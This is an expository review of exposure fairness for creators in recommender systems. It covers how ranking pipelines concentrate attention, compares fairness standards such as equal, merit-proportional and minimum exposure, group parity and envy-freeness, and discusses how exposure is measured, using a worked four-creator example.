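# Exposure fairness for content producers in recommender systems: defining it, measuring it and weighing it against user engagement

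## How recommendation feeds divide up attention

Research on exposure fairness examines how recommender systems divide attention among the people and organisations whose work they recommend. A recommender system is software that selects the few things each user of a platform will see from a large stock of material. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes these systems as intermediaries between users and creators, and says that recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people now consume on online platforms. The people who design these systems therefore also decide, intentionally or not, which creators get an audience.

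A *producer*, usually called a *creator* on social and video feeds, is the person or organisation whose items a platform recommends. An *item* is a single thing that can be recommended, such as a video or a post. An *impression* is one showing of one item to one user. An item's *exposure* is the attention a ranking gives it, measured in impressions or as the probability that a user looks at it. *Engagement* is what users do with the feed, including watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Researchers on exposure fairness try to define how a platform should divide exposure among producers, measure how it actually does, and change the ranking when the two differ. Such a change moves some users away from the items with the highest predicted engagement, so it usually lowers engagement, at least in the short run.

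### From upload to screen

Large platforms cannot run their best prediction models on every item each time someone opens the app, so they narrow down the items in stages. ShareChat, an Indian social video platform, took in about 2 million new items a day in 2024 (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, *Crafting Tomorrow*, 2024).

Recommendation feeds first filter out ineligible items. TikTok says in an undated introduction to its recommendation system that videos must pass moderation to enter its For You feed, and that videos from accounts of under-16s are ineligible.

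The next stage, retrieval, is a fast, rough search that cuts the eligible items, which can number in the billions, down to a short list of candidates. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the standard design, in which one neural network turns the user into a list of numbers (a vector), another does the same for each item, and the system fetches the items whose vectors best match the user's. Platforms often combine several such searches. The simulated short-video platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) draws about 100 candidates from three pools: videos by creators the user follows, videos close to the user's interests, and the 1% of videos gathering interactions fastest, a pool that favours popular items by design.

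A slower and more accurate model then ranks the candidates. TikTok predicts, for each video, how likely the viewer is to like it, share it, comment on it, finish it or skip it, among other things, and combines the predictions into one score. Finally, in re-ranking, the platform changes the order before anyone sees it. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026, and PPC Land reports that the feed ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts from the wider platform by predicted engagement. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, a later step lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors so that one person does not dominate a user's feed. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness among the aims of re-ranking, alongside diversity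 and revenue. However, re-ranking can promote only the items that retrieval has supplied, which limits how much it can help a neglected producer.

Some newer systems generate recommendations with a single model instead of these stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built one called OneRec, which handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main feeds by June 2025, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that most generative recommenders serve as the retrieval stage of an ordinary pipeline. Even OneRec did better in that role. Showing its own top picks raised time in the app by 0.01% over the old system, while using a second model to choose among its 512 candidates raised it by 0.54%.

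At the end of the pipeline, the screen layout determines how much choice the user has. ShareChat's home feed, as Saket and colleagues describe it, shows at most two videos at a time and its grid shows sixteen. In both, the user taps a video to play it. Its scrolling feed, like TikTok's, fills the screen with one video that starts automatically. A user can skip the top item in a list or grid and pick another, but in a full-screen feed the platform chooses the video and the user can only keep watching or swipe on.

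Standard models of attention assume that a person looking down a ranked list engages with one or a few items and then leaves. Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, pointed out that someone who likes a short video usually keeps scrolling, so those models estimate exposure badly in short-video feeds. Position still matters a great deal, because a video far down the feed reaches only the people who scroll that far. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) treats position bias, the extra attention an item gets merely because of its place in the order, as stronger in full-screen feeds than elsewhere. It also notes that engineers commonly count a video as relevant if the viewer watched more than half of it, which favours creators who make short videos.

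### Why exposure concentrates

Even a recommender that predicts perfectly can leave most producers with no viewers. The four-creator feed is an invented example of this. Four creators, A to D, have one video each, and 100 viewers each see one video. Sixty of the viewers like comedy and forty like cooking. The table shows how many seconds of each video the platform predicts each kind of viewer would watch.

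| Creator | Each of 60 comedy viewers | Each of 40 cooking viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 18 |
| D | 6 | 6 |

Ranking by engagement alone shows A to every viewer, because A has the highest number in both columns. Total watch time is 60 × 30 + 40 × 20 = 2,600 seconds, the most this feed can produce. B, C and D get no impressions. Among cooking viewers, C averages 18 seconds to A's 20, yet A gets all 40 impressions. De Pasquale and colleagues make the general point that ranking concentrates attention at the top, so small differences in score can become large differences in visibility, and that better prediction does not remove this effect.

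Real recommenders also make errors, and many of these favour items that are already popular. Researchers call this *popularity bias*, though they disagree on what the term means. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 123 papers. Some apply the term to any emphasis on popular items, while others reserve it for systems that recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The stricter definition is more useful for questions of fairness, because some skew is expected when certain songs and films appeal to more people. The survey calls this expected skew natural bias and focuses on systems that reinforce it.

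One source of the excess is that many systems score an item by the dot product of its vector with the user's. This score grows with the length of the vectors as well as with how closely their directions match. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, explain that popular items appear more often in training and so acquire longer vectors. The extra length raises their rankings even for users whose tastes they fit only loosely.

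New items pose a different problem, called the *cold start*, because the system has little or no record of how anyone responded to them. Engineers often fill the gap by predicting an item's appeal from its content, such as its images and text. Meehan and Pauwels tested whether this gives new items an even chance. They took an Amazon electronics dataset, held back a fifth of the items to serve as new ones, and had several models recommend them. With one model, 50 of the 12,601 new items filled 27.6% of the places in users' top-20 lists, and 1,326 appeared in no list at all. Many of the favoured items turned out to interest only a handful of users. They tended to resemble existing best-sellers, so the model had carried popularity bias over to new items.

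The system often cannot correct these effects, because it learns from data that its own choices produced. In this *feedback loop*, exposure leads to views and likes, the platform retrains its models on them, and the models decide the next round of exposure. After one round of the four-creator feed, the platform has a hundred new observations of A and none of anyone else. Suppose cooking viewers would watch C for 23 seconds, not the predicted 18. C would then deserve those forty impressions on engagement alone, but no new data will reveal this while A keeps them. The platform can correct such errors through *exploration*, showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn it, but this reduces watch time whenever the uncertain item turns out to be worse.

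Chance can start the loop. In the simulated platform of *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, a new video is shown to a random audience of roughly 200 to 500 and enters the general pool only if more than 15% of them engage. A video with 200 impressions needs 31 interactions, so a single one can decide whether it enters. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes a direct test of a head start, also in simulation, in which a pack of make-up remover wipes received slightly more exposure for two rounds and then competed on ordinary terms. Its lead in likes over an otherwise identical run without the boost kept growing after the boost ended. The test covered only one product and used simulated shoppers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

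The strength of the loop depends on the algorithm and on what is being recommended. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers, retraining each recommender every month. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when one item takes all the sales. Under one algorithm, the coefficient was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they chose only recommended items. The same comparison on music-listening data showed only mild changes, and one older algorithm shifted listening towards little-known artists. Concentration grew more slowly as the simulations went on, so it appears to level off before one item takes everything.

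Platforms sometimes answer complaints about concentration by pointing to factors that their formulas exclude. TikTok (2023) acknowledges that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views, but says that neither follower count nor earlier hits are direct factors in its recommendations. A large following could still affect recommendations indirectly, because TikTok's listed signals include whom a viewer follows, and established followers can supply the early engagement that later predictions are based on.

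Concentration is not necessarily unfair. Klimashevskaia and colleagues observe that nobody objects to a best-seller list. If popular items are better, users may want them recommended widely. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly notes that the feedback loop can bring a good item to more people. But it is hard to distinguish popularity that an item earned from popularity that the system created, because both look the same in the data.

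### What is at stake for producers and platforms

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) lists revenue, reputation and career prospects among the benefits of exposure for producers. On a social feed, exposure also brings followers, who make up part of the audience for the next post, and responses from viewers, which give a creator a reason to keep posting. Creators have little control over any of this. Users can refresh the feed or search again, while a creator has to wait for the system to show the work to someone suitable.

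Platforms have their own reason to care about how exposure is divided, because it affects the future supply of content. Saket and colleagues describe a flywheel in which varied content improves users' experience, users engage more, and their engagement motivates creators to make more. This cycle can also break down. De Pasquale and colleagues model two groups of 100 users each who prefer a mainstream creator and one group of 10 who prefer a niche creator. Ranking by relevance gives the mainstream creator about 95% of exposure and the niche creator about 5%. In the model, creators tend to quit when their share drops below 10%, so the niche creator leaves. The best relevance score available to the small group then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the recommender had maximised immediate relevance for everyone.

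The 10% threshold is an assumption, and experiments on live platforms are needed to measure how much real creators reduce their posting when their audience shrinks. The quality of their work may also suffer. In the theoretical model of *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), newcomers who expect the platform to give them little chance put less effort into their work. This makes newcomers weaker as a group, so the platform tests them even less.

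### Producer fairness, user fairness and diversity

Exposure fairness, which is fairness to producers, is easily confused with two other aims. *User fairness* concerns how well a system serves different groups of users. A recommender may be unfair to users if it predicts one group's tastes less accurately than another's, or if it steers minority home buyers to fewer neighbourhoods. In the four-creator feed, someone concerned with user fairness would compare the comedy viewers' 30 seconds with the cooking viewers' 20 and ask whether the platform neglects people who like cooking. The question for producer fairness is why A has all hundred impressions.

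A good recommendation for one user seldom makes another user's recommendations worse. Producers, however, compete for a resource that Ekstrand and colleagues call subtractable, because giving one item the first position in a ranking denies it to the others. A platform can still share the position by placing different items there at different times, so researchers usually judge producer fairness over many rankings.

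*Diversity* is variety in what one user sees. Diversity and producer fairness often rise together, and some of the same methods can improve both, but Ekstrand and colleagues argue that they rest on different concerns and need different measures. If a platform showed every user the same ten creators on ten different subjects, each feed would be varied but no other creator would get any exposure. A platform could also spread exposure widely without giving anyone a varied feed, by showing each user a single favourite creator, different for each user. Barlacchi and colleagues found a milder difference between individual variety and overall exposure in their Amazon simulations. As customers relied more on recommendations, most algorithms concentrated total sales on fewer items, but several of them also led individual customers to spread their own purchases somewhat more evenly.

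## Deciding how much exposure a producer is owed

A platform could hold that it owes producers only the audience that viewers' tastes give them. *ACROCPoLis* (2023), which offers a framework for describing fairness disputes, allows that a recommender may not be unfair if it succeeds in drawing users to items they are more likely to want. On this view, nothing is wrong when A gets all hundred impressions in the four-creator feed.

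An example in Singh and Joachims' *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) makes this view harder to accept. Three men and three women apply for a software job, and each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The men rank first, with scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, followed by the women with 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Under a common model of attention, position *j* receives 1/log₂(1 + *j*) times as much attention as the top position. The men then average 0.71 units of exposure and the women 0.39, so a 4% gap in average relevance becomes a 45% gap in exposure. Singh and Joachims argue that ranking people carries duties that ranking library books does not. They doubt that any one definition of fairness will suit every application, and researchers have since proposed many.

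### Equal, proportional and minimum exposure

The simplest standard is equal exposure. If a platform has *T* impressions and *n* producers, each producer's target is *T*/*n*, which is 25 impressions in the four-creator feed. The platform does not have to judge anyone's merit, which is an advantage when its estimates of merit come from a feedback loop. The feed that meets this target with the least loss of watch time shows A and B only to comedy viewers and C only to cooking viewers, and gives D the remaining places. Watch time is 25 × 30 + 25 × 24 + 25 × 18 + 25 × 6 = 1,950 seconds, 25% below the maximum of 2,600. D's impressions account for 450 of the 650 seconds lost. The main objection to equal exposure is that a video nobody much enjoys gets as large an audience as one that everybody likes.

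The platform must also decide whether to divide exposure among items or among producers. If every item gets an equal share, a producer can gain exposure by cutting one video into ten. If every producer gets an equal share, someone who posts once a year gets as much exposure as someone who posts daily, and a producer can gain more by opening a second account.

Most research on fair ranking instead makes exposure proportional to merit, so that Exposure(*i*)/Merit(*i*) is the same for every producer *i*. Suppose merit is average predicted watch time across all 100 viewers. A then scores 26 seconds, B 19.2, C 13.2 and D 6. Dividing the hundred impressions in these proportions gives targets of about 40, 30, 20 and 9. The best feed that meets them produces about 2,250 seconds, a loss of 13.5%. In *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers*, Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák (2023) defend this standard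 by comparison with the labour market, arguing that equally good creators should receive similar visibility and audiences, and ultimately similar income.

However, Saito and Joachims (2022) point out in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that nobody has given a principled reason for making exposure proportional to merit rather than to, say, merit squared. Using squared merit changes the four targets to about 54, 29, 14 and 3, and reduces the loss to 9.4%. Averaging over all viewers also works against niche creators. C's score is only 13.2 because it includes comedy viewers, who dislike C's cooking video but were never its audience.

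Meeting a proportional target on average may not be enough either. A platform could pick one of four creators by lottery, with odds proportional to merit, and show only that creator to all hundred viewers. Each creator's expected exposure would be proportional to merit, yet three would get nothing. Ionescu and colleagues make this distinction for follower counts, which can be proportional to quality in expectation even when many of the possible outcomes are unfair. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier work, that the creators of the best content are unlikely to end up with the most followers and income.

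An exposure floor is a more modest standard that guarantees each producer at least *m* impressions and leaves the rest to relevance. With a floor of ten, A keeps 70 impressions and the others get ten each. A floor suits a platform that is worried about creators leaving. In the model by De Pasquale and colleagues, where creators tend to quit below a 10% share, a floor at about that level would keep the niche creator. But it would also force the platform to show the third creator in their example, whose content has little value for any user. The same happens with D, whose ten impressions cause 140 of the 220 seconds lost under the floor of ten.

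### Parity between groups

Researchers concerned with discrimination usually compare groups, such as men and women or speakers of two languages. Singh and Joachims wrote three group constraints, borrowing the names from earlier work on fairness in machine learning.

*Demographic parity* requires equal average exposure:

Exposure(G₀) = Exposure(G₁)

where Exposure(G) is the total exposure of a group's members divided by their number. In the job example this costs employers very little. Singh and Joachims measured the quality of the ranking by adding up the applicants' relevance, weighted by the attention each position gets, and the total fell from 3.819 to 3.803. But the constraint takes no account of relevance. When they changed the example so that the women's relevance was 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint produced the same ranking as before, with an unsuitable applicant in roughly every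 second place.

*Disparate treatment*, in their usage, is a departure from exposure proportional to relevance. The constraint that rules it out is merit-proportional exposure applied to groups:

Exposure(G₀)/U(G₀) = Exposure(G₁)/U(G₁)

where U(G) is the group's average relevance. Dividing the left side by the right gives a measure of unfairness, which is 1 when the groups receive equal treatment. In the original job ranking it is 1.75 in the men's favour.

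*Disparate impact* concerns what the exposure brings in, here clicks. Singh and Joachims assume that an item's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance, and they require

Clicks(G₀)/U(G₀) = Clicks(G₁)/U(G₁)

where Clicks(G) is the average per member. This constraint breaks down if one applies it to individual items. An item's clicks divided by its relevance is simply its exposure, so the rule would give every item equal exposure, however good or bad it was. Singh and Joachims accordingly doubt that it makes sense for individuals unless the platform ranks at random.

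Demographic parity is most convincing where no difference in merit could justify unequal exposure. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) finds no apparent reason why white and non-white users of a dating app should have different claims to be seen. However, demographic parity makes suggestions less accurate, so people spend longer finding a good match. In the Breeze case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also said that users may have preferences but the app may not amplify them. A less popular minority has a weaker claim to exposure than a popular one if the app may still reproduce users' preferences, but an equal claim if it must ignore ethnic preferences entirely.

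Group constraints do not prevent unequal exposure within a group. Suppose A and B post in one language and C and D in another. The feed that loses the least engagement while giving the two languages equal exposure gives 50 impressions each to A and C, and none to B or D. Singh and Joachims noticed the same problem in their job example, where exposure still dropped steeply from one man to the next. They suggest adding constraints for further attributes, down to groups of one person if necessary.

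### What exposure is worth to the producer

All these standards except disparate impact count every impression as equally valuable. Saito and Joachims object that a producer benefits only when the right people see an item. A job site could give men and women equal exposure while showing the men for well-paid jobs and the women for badly paid ones. Saito and Joachims therefore measure *impact*, which in their main examples is the expected number of viewers who see an item and find it relevant.

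Their example has two users and two items, and each user sees only the top item. User 1 finds item 1 relevant with probability 0.8 and item 2 with probability 0.3. For user 2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. An item's merit is the sum of its probabilities across users, which is 1.3 for item 1 and 0.7 for item 2. If exposure is proportional to merit, user 1 always sees item 1, while user 2 sees item 1 in 30% of cases and item 2 in the other 70%.

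| Ranking policy | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant item first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Highest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Under merit-proportional exposure, item 2 has an impact of 0.28, lower than the 0.35 it would get from a random order. If it traded places with item 1, its impact would rise to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. Saito and Joachims use *envy*, a term from the mathematics of fair division, for cases where an item would gain from having another's placement. They propose that a fair ranking should be free of envy, and they also require that no item do worse than under random ranking. The merit-proportional version of the four-creator feed fails both tests. Cooking viewers watch C for 369 seconds in all, but C would get about 485 with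 A's placement. D gets 56 seconds, but would get 150 if the platform picked a creator at random for each viewer.

Their remedy is to maximise *Nash social welfare*, the product of all the items' impacts. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the method never leaves an item without any. In the example it shows item 1 to user 1 and item 2 to user 2, and neither item would have more impact with the other's exposure. Saito and Joachims proved that when only the top position counts, the solution passes both tests exactly, and that when people see several positions and each item has enough close substitutes, it passes them approximately.

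They also ran simulations with 100 users and 50 items. When tastes were most concentrated on popular items, merit-proportional exposure left 40% of the items at least 10% worse off than random ranking would. Maximising the product left no item that much worse off. But it gave users less value than the merit-proportional ranking did, and the gap widened as tastes became more concentrated. A modified version that gives more weight to items with more merit recovered most of the difference. It came within about 4% of the merit-proportional ranking's value to users even in the most concentrated case, and reduced envy by over 40%, but it no longer has the general guarantees.

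A stricter egalitarian would use the *max-min* standard, which makes the smallest benefit received by any producer as large as possible. If the benefit is exposure, the result is equal exposure, since one producer's gain is another's loss. If the benefit is a producer's total watch time, the platform has to give the most impressions to the producers whom viewers like least. In the four-creator feed, D needs 56 impressions to reach the same 336 seconds as everyone else, and total watch time falls by almost half. The table compares the feeds that lose the least watch time under each standard. Maximising the product of watch times happens to produce the same feed as equal exposure here.

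| Standard | A | B | C | D | Watch time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Floor of 10 impressions | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.5% |
| Parity between A and B and C and D | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10.8% |
| Proportional to merit (rounded) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 13.5% |
| Equal exposure | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| Max-min watch time | 11 | 14 | 19 | 56 | 48% |

Producers may also want different things. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, observe that an established brand tends to care about sales while a new one is eager to be seen at all. They give each provider *g* its own value for a look, *v*ₑ, and for a purchase, *v*_b. The provider's gain from a ranking is the sum, over its items, of

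(probability that the user looks) × (relevance × *v*_b + *v*ₑ)

A fair ranking makes each provider's gain proportional to an expected gain set in advance. If providers value only exposure, and the expected gain is average relevance, this reduces to merit-proportional exposure. Tu and colleagues built the ranking algorithm EquityRank around this measure of fairness. In simulations on several large recommendation datasets, EquityRank gave better trade-offs between usefulness to users and fairness to providers than earlier methods.

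It is hard to find out what providers need. Tu and colleagues suggest using prices, production costs and the fees that providers would pay for promotion. But a shop that knew how the platform allocated exposure would have a reason to understate how much it values a view. Suppose the platform must give two shops the same expected gain, both value a purchase at 5, and one view in ten leads to a purchase. A shop that also values the view itself at 1 gains 1.5 per view. A shop that values the view itself at nothing gains only 0.5, so the platform must give it three times as many views.

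Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, focus on circumstances instead of preferences. The same exposure can be worth more at one time than another, as with breaking news or a restaurant at lunchtime. They define an item's income as its exposure multiplied by the income that one unit of exposure brings in that context, and require each item's total income over many rankings to be proportional to its relevance. Suppose a view brings a restaurant $1 at lunchtime and 25 cents in mid-afternoon. If two equally relevant restaurants get 100 views each, one at lunchtime and the other in mid-afternoon, they have equal exposure but the first earns $100 and the second $25.

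Li and colleagues tested an algorithm for this standard on public ranking datasets, to which they added income patterns modelled on real advertising and e-commerce logs. It distributed income more fairly than existing fair-ranking methods adapted to the task, and the quality of its rankings remained competitive. The tests varied the value of exposure only over time, and neither Li and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues observed how real providers fared.

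A platform can also change producers' income without changing the ranking, because income depends on the payment rule. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) describes the two most common rules in music streaming. Under *pro-rata* payment, artists share the whole pool in proportion to their total streams. Under *user-centric* payment, the platform divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7 to the pool, and one plays only artist X, 90 times, while the other plays only artist Y, 10 times. Pro-rata payment gives X $12.60 and Y $1.40, while user-centric payment gives them $7 each.

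### Guaranteed reach for political posts

The strongest moral argument for an exposure floor concerns political speech. In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Brown (2026) starts from the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that democratic citizens should have equal opportunity to influence political decisions, informally as well as by voting. Reach is one source of informal influence. On social media it depends partly on money, free time, digital skill and an existing following, and Brown considers the resulting inequalities in reach unfair when they lead to unequal political influence.

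The argument applies to politics in particular because political speakers compete, and a person's political influence shrinks when opponents get far more attention. A small audience is usually enough for someone who wants self-respect or friendship.

Ideally, two people with the same ambition, whose views audiences would find equally worth hearing, would have the same chance of being heard. Platforms cannot check this because they do not know why someone's reach is low. Brown therefore proposes a principle of charity, under which platforms should not assume that little-heard speakers deserve their obscurity. This will sometimes amplify people whom nobody wants to hear, and Brown's case depends largely on the judgement that this risk is smaller than the harm of ignoring people who were unfairly drowned out.

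In Brown's illustration, a platform guarantees every verified account 500 impressions for each of up to ten political posts a week. It shows the posts to people likely to be interested, so a post about bike lanes in Tokyo goes to Tokyo residents who follow local politics. The weekly limit removes any reward for flooding the platform, and posts that break moderation rules do not qualify for the guarantee. Brown is more doubtful about caps on reach, which could stop a video of police brutality from spreading. He has similar doubts about extra reach for disadvantaged groups, which would require sensitive data about users and might be illegal in some countries.

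Brown answers three objections to exposure floors. The first is that platforms are private property, so their owners may exclude anyone they like. Brown replies that an owner's right to exclude depends on what a space is for, which is why a café owner may not turn people away because of their race, and that large platforms now serve as public squares. The second is that floors force unwanted material on users. Brown notes that users could still scroll past it or block the account, and that current feeds already show them a great deal they never asked for. The third is that floors would cost influencers and platforms money. Brown answers that health labels on cigarettes also cost money, and that democratic aims can justify such costs.

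Another problem is that a workable floor depends heavily on how many people would use it, because someone has to view each impression. If all users claimed the full 5,000 impressions a week, the average user would have to see 5,000 guaranteed posts a week, or about 700 a day. If one user in a hundred did so, the figure would be about seven a day. Brown presents the numbers as hypothetical and calls for platform data and simulations to set them.

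In the United States, platforms could also challenge a legally required minimum of exposure on free-speech grounds. *First Amendment Governance* recounts that in *Moody v. NetChoice*, platforms argued that state laws dictating their moderation policies violated their own freedom of expression. Monteiro (2026), in *Platform Federalism*, has a different doubt about regulating platforms in the public interest. Monteiro thinks who governs speech matters more than how they govern it, and rules about how platforms govern speech leave the platforms in charge.

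### What creators and artists call fair

Researchers wrote most of these definitions without asking producers. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with six content creators and seven dating-app users, and had them design their own fairness measures. One creator found it "hard to say what is unfair, just what feels unfair". The creators complained mainly about getting too little exposure and about platforms suppressing or removing posts without explanation. One felt that big creators went viral for doing the same things that small creators did.

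The creators' proposals resemble the academic standards. Two wanted exposure to depend on the quality of the content, not the creator's identity. Another would call a platform fair if average exposure across demographic groups stayed within 5%, which is a form of demographic parity. Others wanted to measure how much of a feed came from small accounts, or thought that a creator's followers should see new posts first. Dating-app users, by contrast, often complained of too much exposure because the app showed them to people they had asked it to exclude, and some received abuse as a result. This supports the argument that exposure benefits producers only when it reaches the right audience.

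Producers also disagreed. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art as theft, while another participant made such art and would have found a ban unfair, so no division of exposure could have satisfied both. Some dating-app users distrusted targets altogether. One feared that developers would stop caring once they had met a target, and another feared that a platform could meet it by driving the affected group away. The study was small, and all six creators were white, so it cannot show how common these views are.

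Interviews with musicians show a similar mixture. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, interviewed artists in the Netherlands in early 2022. The artists agreed that they wanted more control over which of their music the platform recommends and to whom, and they expected platforms to make recommendations more diverse. They disagreed about whether platforms should intervene to improve gender balance or promote local music. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, also found that artists agreed on some subjects but showed no clear direction on others. Many producers care about control and explanation, which no exposure target provides.

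### Choosing a standard in practice

The choice depends first on the harm the platform wants to prevent. If good creators are leaving for lack of an audience, guaranteeing them a minimum exposure near the level at which they quit addresses the problem directly and reduces engagement less than equal exposure would. If the concern is discrimination, the platform has to compare groups and decide whether any difference in measured relevance is a legitimate reason for unequal exposure. If it is not, demographic parity is the right test.

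To reward good work, a platform needs a reliable measure of merit. A score learned from past exposure may repeat the unfairness the platform wants to correct. Exposure in proportion to merit makes sense only once the platform has shown little-seen creators' work to enough suitable viewers. Until then, guaranteeing these creators a minimum amount of exposure gives the platform at least some data to learn from.

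The platform must also know what its producers gain from being seen. Impressions may be an adequate measure for a campaigner who wants to reach the public, but not for a shop, which needs buyers. On a social feed, a hundred impressions could come from a hundred people or from one follower. Bartley and Lerman (2024) argue that definitions borrowed from search and video don't account for this, and that on social media it matters how often users see one another's posts as well as whose posts they see.

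Finally, someone has to decide how much viewers should give up. Neither group of viewers in the four-creator feed likes D, and whether D has a claim to an audience anyway is a question of values. A platform that decides D does have a claim should be able to explain why its viewers ought to accept recommendations they like less.

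## Measuring exposure and how evenly it is spread

Each of these standards assigns producers an amount of exposure, so a platform that adopts one has to measure how much they get. On a live feed, it can count impressions in its logs. Counting is less reliable for lists and grids, where the app may load an item that nobody looks at. It is impossible for a ranking that the platform has not yet used. In both cases, researchers rely on a model of attention.

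### From positions to exposure

The *position-based model* assumes that the chance of a user looking at an item depends only on its position. If *v*(*j*) is the probability that a user examines position *j*, an item in that position has exposure *v*(*j*). The curve in Singh and Joachims' job example, 1/log₂(1 + *j*), is one common choice. Another is

*v*(*j*) = γ^(*j* − 1)

where γ is the user's patience, the probability of going on from one item to the next. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, cite published work that sets γ at 0.8 and at 0.5. The choice matters a great deal. The tenth position gets 29% as much attention as the first under the logarithmic curve, 13% if γ is 0.8, and 0.2% if γ is 0.5.

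Many fair-ranking systems vary the order at random between users, so an item has no fixed position. Its *expected exposure* is the average over all the rankings that the system might produce:

Exposure(*i*) = Σ P(σ) × *v*(position of *i* in σ)

where P(σ) is the probability of ranking σ. Suppose two equally good videos compete for the top two places. Under the logarithmic curve, a fixed order gives one of them an exposure of 1 and the other 0.63. If the system tosses a coin for each user, both have an expected exposure of about 0.82.

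In a full-screen feed, people almost always see a video that is shown to them, so the main uncertainty is how far they scroll. *v*(*j*) is therefore the share of sessions that reach the *j*th video, which the platform can estimate from its logs. If nine in ten viewers continue after each video, 39% of sessions reach the tenth video and 0.6% reach the fiftieth. The logarithmic curve would give 29% and 18%. Jeunen warned about this kind of error when applying list models to short-video feeds.

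Full-screen impressions also vary in length, from a fraction of a second to several minutes. A platform can require a minimum viewing time before it counts an impression. But the longer the minimum, the more the count reflects how much people liked the video rather than how much opportunity the creator had.

### Adding up over items and over time

The platform measures a producer's exposure by adding up the exposure of everything they have posted. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) then divide this total by the number of items, so that a large catalogue alone does not make a producer look favoured. Totals and averages can rank producers in opposite orders. For example, a creator whose ten videos get 1,000 impressions altogether has a higher total than one whose only video gets 300, but a lower average, at 100 impressions per video.

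Researchers also have to decide how to treat very small producers. Li and colleagues merged all producers with fewer than ten items into a single artificial producer. In their beer-review dataset, this combined 614 breweries into one and left 637 producers in total. They acknowledge that merging can hide inequality among small producers, whom exposure fairness is often meant to help.

Researchers usually judge fairness over many rankings, an approach known as *amortised fairness*. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) formalised it in *Equity of Attention*. Their standard, *equity of amortised attention*, applies merit-proportional exposure to running totals, so each item's accumulated attention should be proportional to its accumulated relevance. A system can rank an item lower than it deserves today if it makes up the difference later.

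The result depends on the period over which the platform counts impressions. A creator who gets 1,200 impressions in January and none for the rest of the year has the same annual total as one who gets 100 a month. Only a shorter period would show the difference, which matters to creators who live on the income.

### When the exposure model is wrong

The position-based model fails when items affect one another's exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) discusses outliers, which are items that stand out from their neighbours, such as a paper with far more citations than the others on a page of search results. Earlier work by Sarvi and others had found that outliers draw more attention than their position predicts, leaving less for the other items. If a randomised system sometimes produces rankings with outliers, nobody can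 calculate the expected exposure of the items in those rankings, or therefore tell whether the system is fair.

Heuss and colleagues propose avoiding these rankings. An item's chance of appearing in each position, and therefore its expected exposure under the model, can be the same in different mixtures of rankings. Their method, FELIX, finds one such mixture, keeps the rankings without outliers, and reshuffles the rest, up to 20 times. They tested it on two academic search datasets, counting a paper as an outlier if its citations were more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average of the ten papers displayed. On the 2020 dataset, the probability of showing a ranking with an outlier fell from 39% to 20%, with no loss of relevance or of fairness as estimated by the model. The experiment did not track what users looked at, so the benefit depends on whether the papers with outlying citation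 counts are the ones that attract attention.

Videos in a full-screen feed affect one another's exposure even though they appear one at a time. When a video makes people close the app, every creator further down the feed loses exposure.

### Merit estimates inherit past exposure

Any measure that compares exposure with merit needs an estimate of merit. Platforms usually base this estimate on past engagement, but total engagement depends on exposure as well as appeal. After one round of the four-creator feed under pure engagement ranking, A has 2,600 seconds of watch time and the others have none. If the platform measures merit by total watch time, A has all of the merit and all of the exposure, so exposure looks perfectly proportional to merit.

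Dividing watch time by impressions removes this direct effect, but it leaves B, C and D with no score. The result also depends on who saw each video. C's average, for example, is lower if comedy viewers saw it too. Small samples add error. If 15% of 200 viewers engage with a video, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

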